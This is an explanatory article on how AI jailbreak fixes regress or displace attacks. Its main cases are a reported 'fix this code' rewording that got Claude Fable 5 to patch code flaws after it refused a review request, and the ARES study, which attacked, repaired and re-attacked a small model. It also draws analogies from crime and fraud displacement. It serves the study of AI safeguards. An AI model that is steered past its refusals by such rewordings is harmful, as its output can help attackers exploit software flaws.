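An attack that still gets past the filter after a fix may also give the attacker worse answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguise attacks to Claude Opus 4, the model's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. But they take the gap between the two attacks as a sign that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

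### Fixes that stop working

A change made for some other reason can later undo a fix, which software engineers call a regression. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on common, harmless data sets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful data did. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters that produce the model's refusals, and a set of polite customer-service emails contains nothing that would preserve those refusals. The paper tested models from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

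If a customer fine-tunes the main model, a separate classifier stays the same, but a probe may become less accurate because it was trained on the model's earlier activations. If a developer retrains the classifier or relaxes its threshold to reduce over-refusal, an old jailbreak might get through again.

Engineers guard against this with regression tests, in which they try old exploits on each new version. OpenAI, for example, reran earlier jailbreaks on Astra. For a language model, the tester should run each exploit many times. An exploit that works on 2% of attempts would fail in a single test 98% of the time, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the fix still held.

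Later changes sometimes undo software patches too. Developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, fixed one flaw in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016. Attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022, according to Stone (2022) of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws.

### Variants of known software flaws

Attackers exploit variants of old flaws more often than flaws whose patches have regressed. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reviews 41 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available) from 2022. Seventeen (41%) were variants of already public flaws, and Google lists only two of these as regressed patches. Eight were variants of zero-days that attackers had already used in 2020 or 2021.

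The share had been 25% in 2020, according to Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021). Google warns that part of the rise may come from defenders getting better at recognising variants. The 2022 share also may not apply to recent years. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, a record 48% of them in business software and equipment.

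Many variants exist because the vendor blocked only the route that the known exploit took. The patch for one iPhone flaw checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum, so attackers could exploit the flaw again with a different number. Google calls a patch correct if it completely stops exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive if it also covers every place where the flaw occurs.

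To write a thorough patch, Stone recommends identifying the root cause, looking for the same mistake elsewhere, and then checking the patch against the root cause and not just the sample exploit. She estimated that more thorough patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18 zero-days found in the first half of 2022.

### Why a model's root cause is harder to find

The iPhone flaw came from a missing check on a size value. An engineer can add the check, look for other places where the program handles similar values, and confirm that nothing outside the allowed range gets through.

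A model's refusals come from the same billions of parameters that produce everything else it writes, not from a line of code that someone could correct in this way. A change that blocks one jailbreak may therefore affect harmless answers too. There is also no exact rule to restore, such as a requirement that a size fall between two numbers, because whether a request about payment code should be allowed can depend on who sends it.

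It is also unclear what counts as a variant. Peng and colleagues grouped Morse code with the Caesar cipher because both encode the request, but a classifier that has learned to recognise shifted letters might not recognise Morse code. A broader definition of the weakness, as a failure to recognise disguised harmful requests, would cover the variants but wouldn't show the developer what to change. Testing can't establish that the fix is complete, because people can phrase a request in more ways than anyone could try.

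Some weaknesses in AI systems have a cause that engineers can identify, especially in the software around the model. Examples include the error that let 128 tokens through and the separation of the two classifiers. Joining them into the exchange classifier made a family of disguises harder to use. But the exchange classifier still had to judge each conversation, and one tester found a universal jailbreak for it after 100 hours.

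## What happened when Claude Fable 5's safeguards were bypassed and fixed?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later, after the US government placed it under export controls. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. The case left an unusually public record of one exploit and its fix, although most of the technical details come from Anthropic.

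### "Fix this code"

Researchers at Amazon found the exploit within days of the release. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper at Anthropic's request, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and added new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches.

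A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so its patches also show where the flaws are. A thief with a stolen copy of a company's payment code could use the patches to work out how to attack the live system. A script that tests a patch can also come close to an attack, because testing a patch can involve trying to trigger the flaw. This may explain why Moussouris mentions only test scripts, while Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

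Fable 5 refused the task in one wording and did much of it in another, so the second wording was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, regardless of how much harm it could do. Moussouris does not consider any of this a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing is what defenders do every day.

### The export controls

The finding reached the White House partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department issued its directive.

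The directive of 12 June barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Much of what is public about the government's reasoning comes from other people. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They understood the government's justification to be that Fable 5 gave attackers help they could not get from other models. They disputed this, and argued that the controls took good tools away from defenders while foreign rivals were advancing. Kahn also relays an unnamed source's claim in Axios that Anthropic had angered the White House by choosing Moussouris as a reviewer, because officials there saw her as a political opponent. This claim is weak evidence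 about the government's motives. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

On 26 June the government let some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore returned first, but only to users the government had approved.

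The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's published commitments include giving government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, notifying officials of significant jailbreaks, and supplying computing power for joint research. The department therefore based its decision on more than the new classifier.

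### Could weaker models do the same?

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from the Amazon report. It says that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, other models would have given the attacker in the report's examples the same help as Fable 5.

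Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the controls lifted. Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter made similar claims about other models, but these were expert judgements, not published tests.

The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in the report, some of which were already public and may have been in the models' training data. The more important question is whether "fix this code" would also lead Fable 5 to patch difficult, unknown flaws that no weaker model could find. Those patches would give an attacker new information, however innocent the request sounded. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its Mythos-class models, and Kahn notes that it did not unlock the most potent of these, chaining several vulnerabilities into a complete attack, but neither gives results from harder code.

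### Safety margins

Anthropic says its classifiers blocked the first request because it fell within their safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests that they block on purpose. The margin also makes dangerous requests harder to disguise.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and requests for real attack tools usually score above 70. If the developer blocks everything above 70, an attacker can get a request through by disguising it so that its score falls from 80 to 60. Lowering the threshold to 40 would block that disguised request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

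Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, the Amazon technique was a minor jailbreak because it got into the margin but did not reach the dangerous behaviour behind it. On 30 June it said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far appeared to be of this kind. A wide margin probably leads to more such reports, because getting the model to do any harmless but blocked task counts as bypassing a safeguard.

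In July Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block, in four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
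| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained seems to belong in the two lower categories. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, which is good evidence that the output did little harm but weaker evidence that the safeguards worked as intended.

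### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

Fewer than 1% of cases got through when Anthropic tried the Amazon method against the new classifier, and the figure covers only that method. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of cases, how much the code and wording varied, or whether a case was a single attempt or several attempts at the same request. The last detail matters because even a small chance per attempt adds up when an attacker keeps trying.

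The 99% figure doesn't measure performance against other techniques because Anthropic did not count them. Suppose a publisher of detective novels trains a filter that blocks 99 out of 100 requests for a quiz about the last chapter. If a reader then asks for a crossword whose answers reveal the murderer, the filter might block every such request or none of them, and its score on quizzes would still be 99%.

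Anthropic says it targeted the behaviour and not just the prompt, which gives some reason to expect protection beyond the exact technique. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on one version of a jailbreak also stopped most attempts with another version, though it let through more of these than of the version it was trained on. But many ordinary programming tasks require a model to notice flaws. For instance, Anthropic lists translating code into more secure languages as a benign use, and a good translation would have to leave out the old flaws. Testers would need to try techniques that Anthropic left out of the classifier's training to find out how far the fix extends, and Anthropic's announcement reports no such test.

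Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and because it includes the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had already bypassed, it doesn't measure how much the fix helped.

### The cost to defenders

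A block rate is hard to judge without the false alarm rate, because a developer can raise the first by blocking too much. A classifier that refused every request containing code would stop the Amazon technique every time. Anthropic says only that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Moussouris had predicted this in June, when she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because the prompts were real defensive requests, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. After Fable 5 returned, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She added that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models.

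She was partly right. Anthropic says it blocked the technique, so some kind of fix was possible, but the classifier also stops more harmless requests, as she had expected. Her article gives no figure for that increase either, so it is unclear how serious the drawback is.

The fix also does less to withhold these particular vulnerabilities than the 99% figure might suggest. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so a user could get much the same help unless Opus 4.8 refuses. Rerouting requests this way makes sense if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 can do and other models cannot, but it would make little sense as a way to keep the flaws in the Amazon report from an attacker.

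### Later tests of Fable 5

On 29 July, four weeks after Fable 5's return, FAR.AI published the results of a search for universal jailbreaks, which found none for Fable 5. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, drawing on more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 with this method would cost more than $14,200.

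This is good evidence that known techniques do not easily unlock a whole domain of harmful requests. It does little to help find successors to the Amazon exploit, because a technique that restored access to only one borderline task would not have counted as universal.

Public reports of a later bypass that give a date and enough detail to check are hard to find, but bypasses may have happened without becoming public. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and those reports can stay private. Attackers have even less reason to publish what they find.

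### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

During the dispute over Fable 5, there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic argued that developers therefore had no standard for deciding which findings to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. Its July draft proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

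Under the draft, a reviewer scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds the results:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different targets or tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker obtain it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the scoring stops and the jailbreak receives CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

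Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw then, when no other tool could, and finding it today, when every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing both times, but the second jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because the attacker gains nothing.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Tom's Hardware finds the two proposals strikingly similar but has no confirmation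 that Anthropic helped write the Forum's.

The Forum's framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope describe how serious it is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how likely attackers are to use it. The last two columns of the table illustrate the scores using "fix this code" and are not an official rating.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | As Anthropic describes the exploit | If it unlocked Fable 5's full cyber abilities |
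|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the model without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer it | A novice can start an automated task with little effort | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 3 |

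In the first case, capability gain is 0 because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Scope might be 1 because the exploit works on more than one piece of code but only for a narrow kind of task. Deployment might also be 1 because of the manual steps. Discovery is 3 because the three words appeared in the press.

These scores add up to 5 out of 12, mostly because of the publicity. But capability gain also caps the rating, so an exploit that scores 0 on it stays at the bottom of the scale however famous it becomes. An attacker who could get the same list of flaws from GPT-5.5 would lose almost nothing if Fable 5 refused, so fixing the exploit would prevent little harm. In the second case, the scores add up to 10 and the cap no longer lowers the rating. The prompt is just as easy to find and use, but the attacker now gets help that isn't available elsewhere.

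The same reasoning applies to flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market, so a jailbreak that provides an equivalent scores 0 for capability gain. If the model helped them run a better attack than they could buy, the score would rise. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still cause harm, but that ordinary security practices and the platform's usual policies should deal with it.

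A rating of this kind depends on comparisons with other tools. In June, the government imposed its controls three days after the release, and Anthropic reported its comparison with weaker models only when the controls ended. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known what to test, but they would still have needed to run the tests.

A jailbreak's capability-gain score can also fall without anyone fixing the exploit. Tom's Hardware includes models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives that keep a score low. If another company released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could drop to 0 for capability gain, even though Fable 5 was no safer.

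## How can displacement be told apart from the discovery of an old weakness?

Suppose someone finds a new way past Fable 5's safeguards a month after Anthropic blocked "fix this code". The fix may have pushed attackers towards the new exploit, which would be displacement, and the timing would suggest this. Alternatively, the weakness may have been there since the release and be the easiest one left. Or the fix may have created it, since retraining a classifier to catch one kind of request can make it worse at recognising another.

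Displacement and the discovery of an old weakness can overlap. Attackers can move to a weakness that is years old or to one that the fix has just created, and a tester can find either before any attacker has moved.

### Testing each explanation

| Explanation | What to check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness is old | Run the new exploit on the version from before the fix | It works about as often there as on the current version |
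| The fix created or worsened the weakness | Run the exploit on two versions that differ only in the fix | It fails, or works much less often, on the older one |
| Attackers moved to it | Count attempts on this channel before and after the fix, including failed ones | Attempts rise by more than on a comparable channel, ideally from the same people |

If the developer also updated the model in the week of the fix, nobody can tell which change made a new exploit possible. An exploit tuned against the new classifier may fail on the old one only because of its wording. Before testers conclude that the weakness is new, they should therefore put as much effort into finding variants that work on the old version as they put into attacking the new one. Experiments on repaired models can control for both problems.

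A red team's job is to try other methods when one is blocked, so its switch to photographs after the chat filter blocks its quizzes is not evidence of displacement. Real attackers' failed attempts are more useful because they show where people are directing their effort.

### Why a before-and-after count is not enough

The number of successful attacks a developer knows about depends on how many people try, how often they succeed, and how many successes the developer notices. Suppose the publisher of detective novels filters quiz requests, and known successes with photographed questions then rise from 20 a month to 40. Any of these changes could explain the increase:

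- Readers sent 400 photographs in both months and 10% worked, but staff noticed only half of the successes before the filter and all of them afterwards.
- Readers sent 400 photographs in both months and staff noticed every success, but the success rate rose from 5% to 10%.
- The success rate stayed at 10% and staff noticed every success, but readers sent 400 photographs instead of 200.

Only the last involves more attempts, and even that might not be displacement. If the chatbot had twice as many readers in the second month, the number of photographs might have doubled even if no filter had been added. The publisher needs a comparison that shows what would have happened without the filter.

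### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have a simple measure that includes such a comparison, the weighted displacement quotient. Bowers and Johnson (2003) introduced it in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* to study whether anti-burglary schemes moved burglary to other places. It uses three counts, each taken before and after the change. A is the count of attacks on the protected target, B is the count in the place where attacks might move, and C is the count for a control that the change should not affect.

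Quotient = (B/C after − B/C before) ÷ (A/C after − A/C before)

For the publisher, A could be attempts to get endings by text, and B could be attempts by photograph. C could be attempts to get around the limit of five free questions a day, which a quiz filter shouldn't affect. Suppose A falls from 100 to 40, B rises from 50 to 80, and C stays at 200.

- B/C rises from 0.25 to 0.40, a change of +0.15.
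- A/C falls from 0.50 to 0.20, a change of −0.30.
- The quotient is 0.15 ÷ −0.30 = −0.5.

Text attempts fell by 60 and photograph attempts rose by 30, so half of the gain was displaced. According to *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011), a quotient below −1 means that the harm to B exceeds the benefit to A. A positive quotient means diffusion of benefits, provided that attacks on A fell.

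The control can reverse the result. If C had doubled to 400 because the chatbot had twice as many readers, the same counts for A and B would give +0.125. Photograph attempts would still have risen from 50 to 80, but proportionally less than the number of readers.

The quotient can also mislead when the protection doesn't work. If attacks on both A and B rise relative to the control, the quotient is positive because both changes have the same sign, so the result looks like diffusion. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for US police, says there is no need to look for displacement if crime has not fallen in the target area.

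Small counts are another problem. If A fell from 10 to 4, B rose from 5 to 8 and C stayed at 20, the quotient would again be −0.5, but B's three extra attempts could easily be due to chance. In *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, Wheeler (2018) says that researchers can't calculate confidence intervals for the quotient and presents a related statistic that allows them.

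The quotient's meaning depends on whether the publisher counts attempts or successes. If the publisher counts successes, a filter that made photographs easier to exploit would produce the same negative value as readers switching to photographs.

Guerette works through a case from Lancashire, England, where the police and their partners improved lighting and fencing, enforced housing law and worked with young people in a deprived neighbourhood. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. These counts give a quotient of about +0.26, so the surrounding area benefited about a quarter as much as the neighbourhood. Guerette's guide gives 0.411, which doesn't follow from the counts, but either figure indicates diffusion.

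### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or less rewarding, for instance with better locks. Guerette's guide gives the results for 102 evaluations, many of which checked for several kinds of displacement. Evaluators found signs of displacement in 26% of these checks and signs of diffusion of benefits in 27%.

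| What might change | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Type of target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearly half of the checks were about place, and these account for most of the diffusion. In the other 300 checks combined, displacement was more common than diffusion, at 28% against 17%. An attacker who switches from text to photographs to get past an AI's controls has changed method, and one who switches to another company's model has changed target, so the overall figures make diffusion look more likely than the closest comparisons do.

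The percentages don't measure how much crime moved. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare displacement with the gain, displacement was smaller on average. Guerette also warns that many of the studies were too weakly designed to support confident conclusions, so the reviewers recorded only whether the results were consistent with displacement or diffusion.

Later reviews of other kinds of intervention reached similar conclusions. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) found that displacement was far from inevitable after geographically focused policing, and that diffusion appeared more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of interventions in areas larger than crime hot spots, where displacement was also uncommon. Results still vary between individual projects. When Cahill used the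 quotient to study the rebuilding of public housing, the two sites in Washington, D.C. consistently showed diffusion, while the results from Milwaukee were mixed and included some displacement.

These reviews are good evidence that blocked crime doesn't always move nearby, but weaker evidence that it doesn't move further away or change form. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* argues that conventional evaluations are poor at detecting displacement, partly because researchers design them to detect the main effect. Guerette adds that offenders may move to another police force's area or to crimes that victims rarely report, so the studies may undercount displacement.

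### Metal detectors and terrorist attacks

US airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, according to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*. Landes studied hijackings, the attacks the detectors were meant to prevent, while Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also studied other kinds of attack, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988.

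They tracked how the numbers of each kind of attack changed together over time, and whether those numbers shifted when a government introduced a new policy. Some kinds of attack were substitutes, where one rose when the other became harder, and others were complements, which rose and fell together. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that the detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and other hostage-taking, including kidnappings. The University of Alabama's account describes the substitution as one for one. If so, the detectors protected aircraft but didn't reduce the total number of attacks.

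Harm can also change in ways the total number doesn't show. The US National Science Foundation relays Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people. Criminologists call a move to more harmful crimes malign displacement and a move to less harmful ones benign displacement. An attacker's move from a strong AI model to one that can give much less help would be benign.

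This is the clearest example of displacement in the three fields, but it comes from one historical series without a randomly chosen control. Many other things affected terrorism between 1968 and 1988, and a statistical model can account for them only partly. A review summary from Public Safety Canada, the Canadian government's security department, accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that there "may" be displacement. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism.

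### Card fraud after chip cards

Chips make payment cards harder to counterfeit but don't protect online purchases, where the buyer only types in the card's details. Chips are therefore a useful comparison for an AI fix that protects one channel and leaves another unchanged.

*Future of US Fraud in Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that counterfeit card fraud in Britain fell to £47.6 million by 2010, when nearly all cards and terminals used chips, and to £24.2 million by 2017. Losses from lost or stolen cards rose by nearly 110% after 2010. King calls this surprising because Britain had also introduced PINs, which should have made stolen cards hard to use. Criminals may have switched from copying cards to stealing them, but the increase came after most of the fall in counterfeiting, so the figures alone don't establish that they did.

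Fraud may also have moved abroad. PYMNTS's *Europe's EMV Transition Forces Fraud Abroad* reports that 78% of counterfeit fraud took place outside the European payments area in 2011, after most of the area had adopted chips. That share could have risen simply because fraud fell inside the area. But PYMNTS says fraud was also rising in countries without chips, which fits displacement better.

The main dispute is over whether chip cards pushed fraud online. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, says that the rate of fraud in purchases without a physical card rose in many countries immediately after they introduced chips, as criminals changed targets. But *EMV's counterintuitive effect on fraud trends*, in American Banker, attributes the growth to online shopping and stolen data. *Common knowledge was wrong*, also in American Banker, notes that the shift in the United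 States appeared to begin before chips were widespread, which suggests that chips didn't start it.

Measuring fraud as a share of online spending helps answer the objection that fraud rose because people shopped online more. If spending and fraud both double, the rate stays the same, so a higher rate needs another explanation. Thefts of card data could still explain the increase. The evidence makes some displacement likely, especially since the pattern appeared in several countries, but it doesn't show how much of the rise chips caused.

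It is doubtful that chips reduced counterfeit fraud in one part of the US market. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) examined debit cards on networks that use separate messages to authorise and complete a payment. After the move to chips, the counterfeit fraud rate on these networks had not fallen, and the overall rate of fraud with a physical card had risen. Without a fall in counterfeiting, a rise in fraud elsewhere could hardly be displacement caused by chips.

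Hayashi also found that card issuers' losses on these payments fell while those of merchants and cardholders rose. Since October 2015, merchants without chip terminals have had to cover counterfeit fraud on chip cards (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*). A bank that counted only its own losses could therefore have seen them fall while the overall fraud rate rose.

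### When to expect displacement

These results make more sense if attackers weigh costs against rewards. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes protective measures as ways to raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success. An attacker's expected gain is the chance of success times the value of the goal, minus the cost of the attack.

Suppose two fraudsters want the same help from an AI model. It is worth $1,000 to one and $500 to the other. Each can use a text jailbreak, which costs $100 in time and accounts, or a photograph jailbreak, which costs $300. A fix cuts the text jailbreak's chance of success from 80% to 5%.

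| | Text before the fix | Text after the fix | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| Cost | $100 | $100 | $300 |
| Expected gain if the goal is worth $1,000 | $700 | −$50 | $200 |
| Expected gain if the goal is worth $500 | $300 | −$75 | −$50 |

Both fraudsters start with text. After the fix, the first switches to photographs, and the second gives up because every option now loses money. The same fix displaces one attack and prevents the other, so partial displacement is reasonable to expect. The photograph weakness was equally old and equally exploitable in both cases.

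An attack can move only if the attacker can reach the goal elsewhere. When police closed a street market for marijuana in Newport News, Virginia, critics claimed that the dealing had moved to another drug market. But that market sold heroin, and Guerette reports that none of the marijuana dealers turned up there.

The goal must also be worth the effort and expense of the alternative, given the chance of failure. In Guerette's example, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket after the local one improves its security. People with stronger motives, such as career criminals and those with an addiction, are more likely to make the effort.

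Finally, the attacker has to know about the alternative or be willing to look for it. If a shop stops selling alcohol to minors, its young customers may not know which other shops would serve them. Searching takes time, so displacement can appear months after a fix, and a short study may miss it.

The same reasoning explains diffusion of benefits. If the first fraudster wrongly believes that the fix also covers photographs, and puts the chance of success at 20%, the expected gain falls to −$100. The fraudster gives up, even though photographs work as well as before. Guerette describes two such effects. Deterrence occurs when offenders are unsure how far the added risk extends, and discouragement occurs when they overestimate the effort relative to the reward. Both depend on offenders' beliefs, so the benefit may fade once someone tests the unprotected target.

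### Where the comparison with AI holds

People who misuse AI also have limited time, money and skill, so a fix that makes an attack harder should stop some of them, especially those who were only curious. They often can't see which channels a fix covers, so it could also deter them from trying channels that the developer has not changed. Attackers with a method that works on one model are also likely to try it on similar models first, much as burglars prefer familiar targets and techniques.

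The comparison is weakest on distance. Much of the reassuring evidence comes from offenders who would have had to travel to unfamiliar streets, whereas someone refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds. Knowledge of an exploit also spreads more easily than a burglar's skill at opening windows, because an attacker can post a working prompt online for thousands of strangers to copy. Two of the conditions for displacement, an easy alternative and knowledge of it, should therefore be easier to meet in AI than in burglary. Whether blocked attackers actually move also depends on the first condition, and finding out requires evidence about their behaviour.

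Some apparent diffusion in AI may have a purely technical cause. If a developer retrains a classifier that reads both typed messages and the text in photographs, attacks through both channels may fail more often. A fall in attacks through photographs then isn't diffusion, because the fix covered that channel too.

Attacks are also harder to count in AI. A burglary usually has a victim who can report it, but a successful jailbreak may leave only a conversation that the classifiers failed to flag. A developer can't see attempts on a rival's model or on a downloaded copy of an open-weight one, so it could record fewer attacks on A and no change at B because attackers had moved somewhere it doesn't monitor. A comparison channel is also hard to choose, since an attacker can reach nearly every channel and a model update may affect all of them at once.

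A developer that keeps old versions of its model and classifiers can quickly run a new exploit on them to find out whether the weakness existed before the fix. Criminologists have no equivalent test, because nobody can restore a street to the way it was before the police arrived and see whether the same burglary would have worked.

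## After a fix, does the same system fail in a different way?

Several research groups have attacked a system, repaired it and attacked it again. The second attack always exposed some weakness, but the extent depended heavily on the attacker.

Suppose a tester gets the detective publisher's chatbot to reveal endings with 60 of 100 quiz prompts, and the publisher trains the chatbot to refuse them. The tester sends the same prompts again and only 2 work, so the training has had an effect. After a week of studying what the chatbot still answers, the tester might write 100 new prompts and succeed with 30. A colleague who starts with photographs might succeed with 70. All three success rates come from after the fix, so a second-round rate means little without a description of the second-round attacker.

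### Sending the same attacker back

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) repaired a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B, together with its reward model, which scores the language model's answers during training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if the reward model scores harmful answers highly, more training can make the language model worse.

An attacker model with its refusals removed built each prompt from four parts: a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert wants to fake a video to show a jury the risks of AI-generated evidence. Parts that had worked appeared more often in later prompts. The attacker also wrote a harmful answer and a safe answer to each prompt, and the researchers checked how the reward model scored them.

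The repair had two steps. Liang and colleagues retrained the reward model on its mistakes, then used its corrected scores to retrain the language model on the prompts that had worked. The search had found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5% before the repair. In a second round, the rate was 4.3%. (The paper's scheme also counts cases in which only the reward model fails, so this may not equal the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer.)

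Liang and colleagues don't describe any change to the attacker for the second round. The attacker could still favour whichever parts worked on the repaired model, so the test was harder than a replay of old prompts. But it sent only single text messages, built from the same kinds of topics, personas, goals and tactics that had produced the training data for the repair. The method isn't designed to stop attacks that add an optimised string of odd characters to a request, and it may miss attacks that use long conversations or images. The 4.3% is therefore good evidence that the repair worked against this family of attacks, but little evidence about others.

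Tests with fixed sets of prompts suggest that the repair also helped on prompts that weren't used to make it. The share of completely safe answers rose from 75% to 95% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 79% to 97% on StrongReject, a similar set.

The remaining failures often involved complex reasoning or ambiguous requests, where people might disagree about whether an answer would be harmful. The paper gives no counts. It seems more likely that the fix removed the easy failures and left hard ones that were already there, though it's possible that the repaired model fails in a new way. Testing the original model on the prompts that still cause failures would show which explanation is right.

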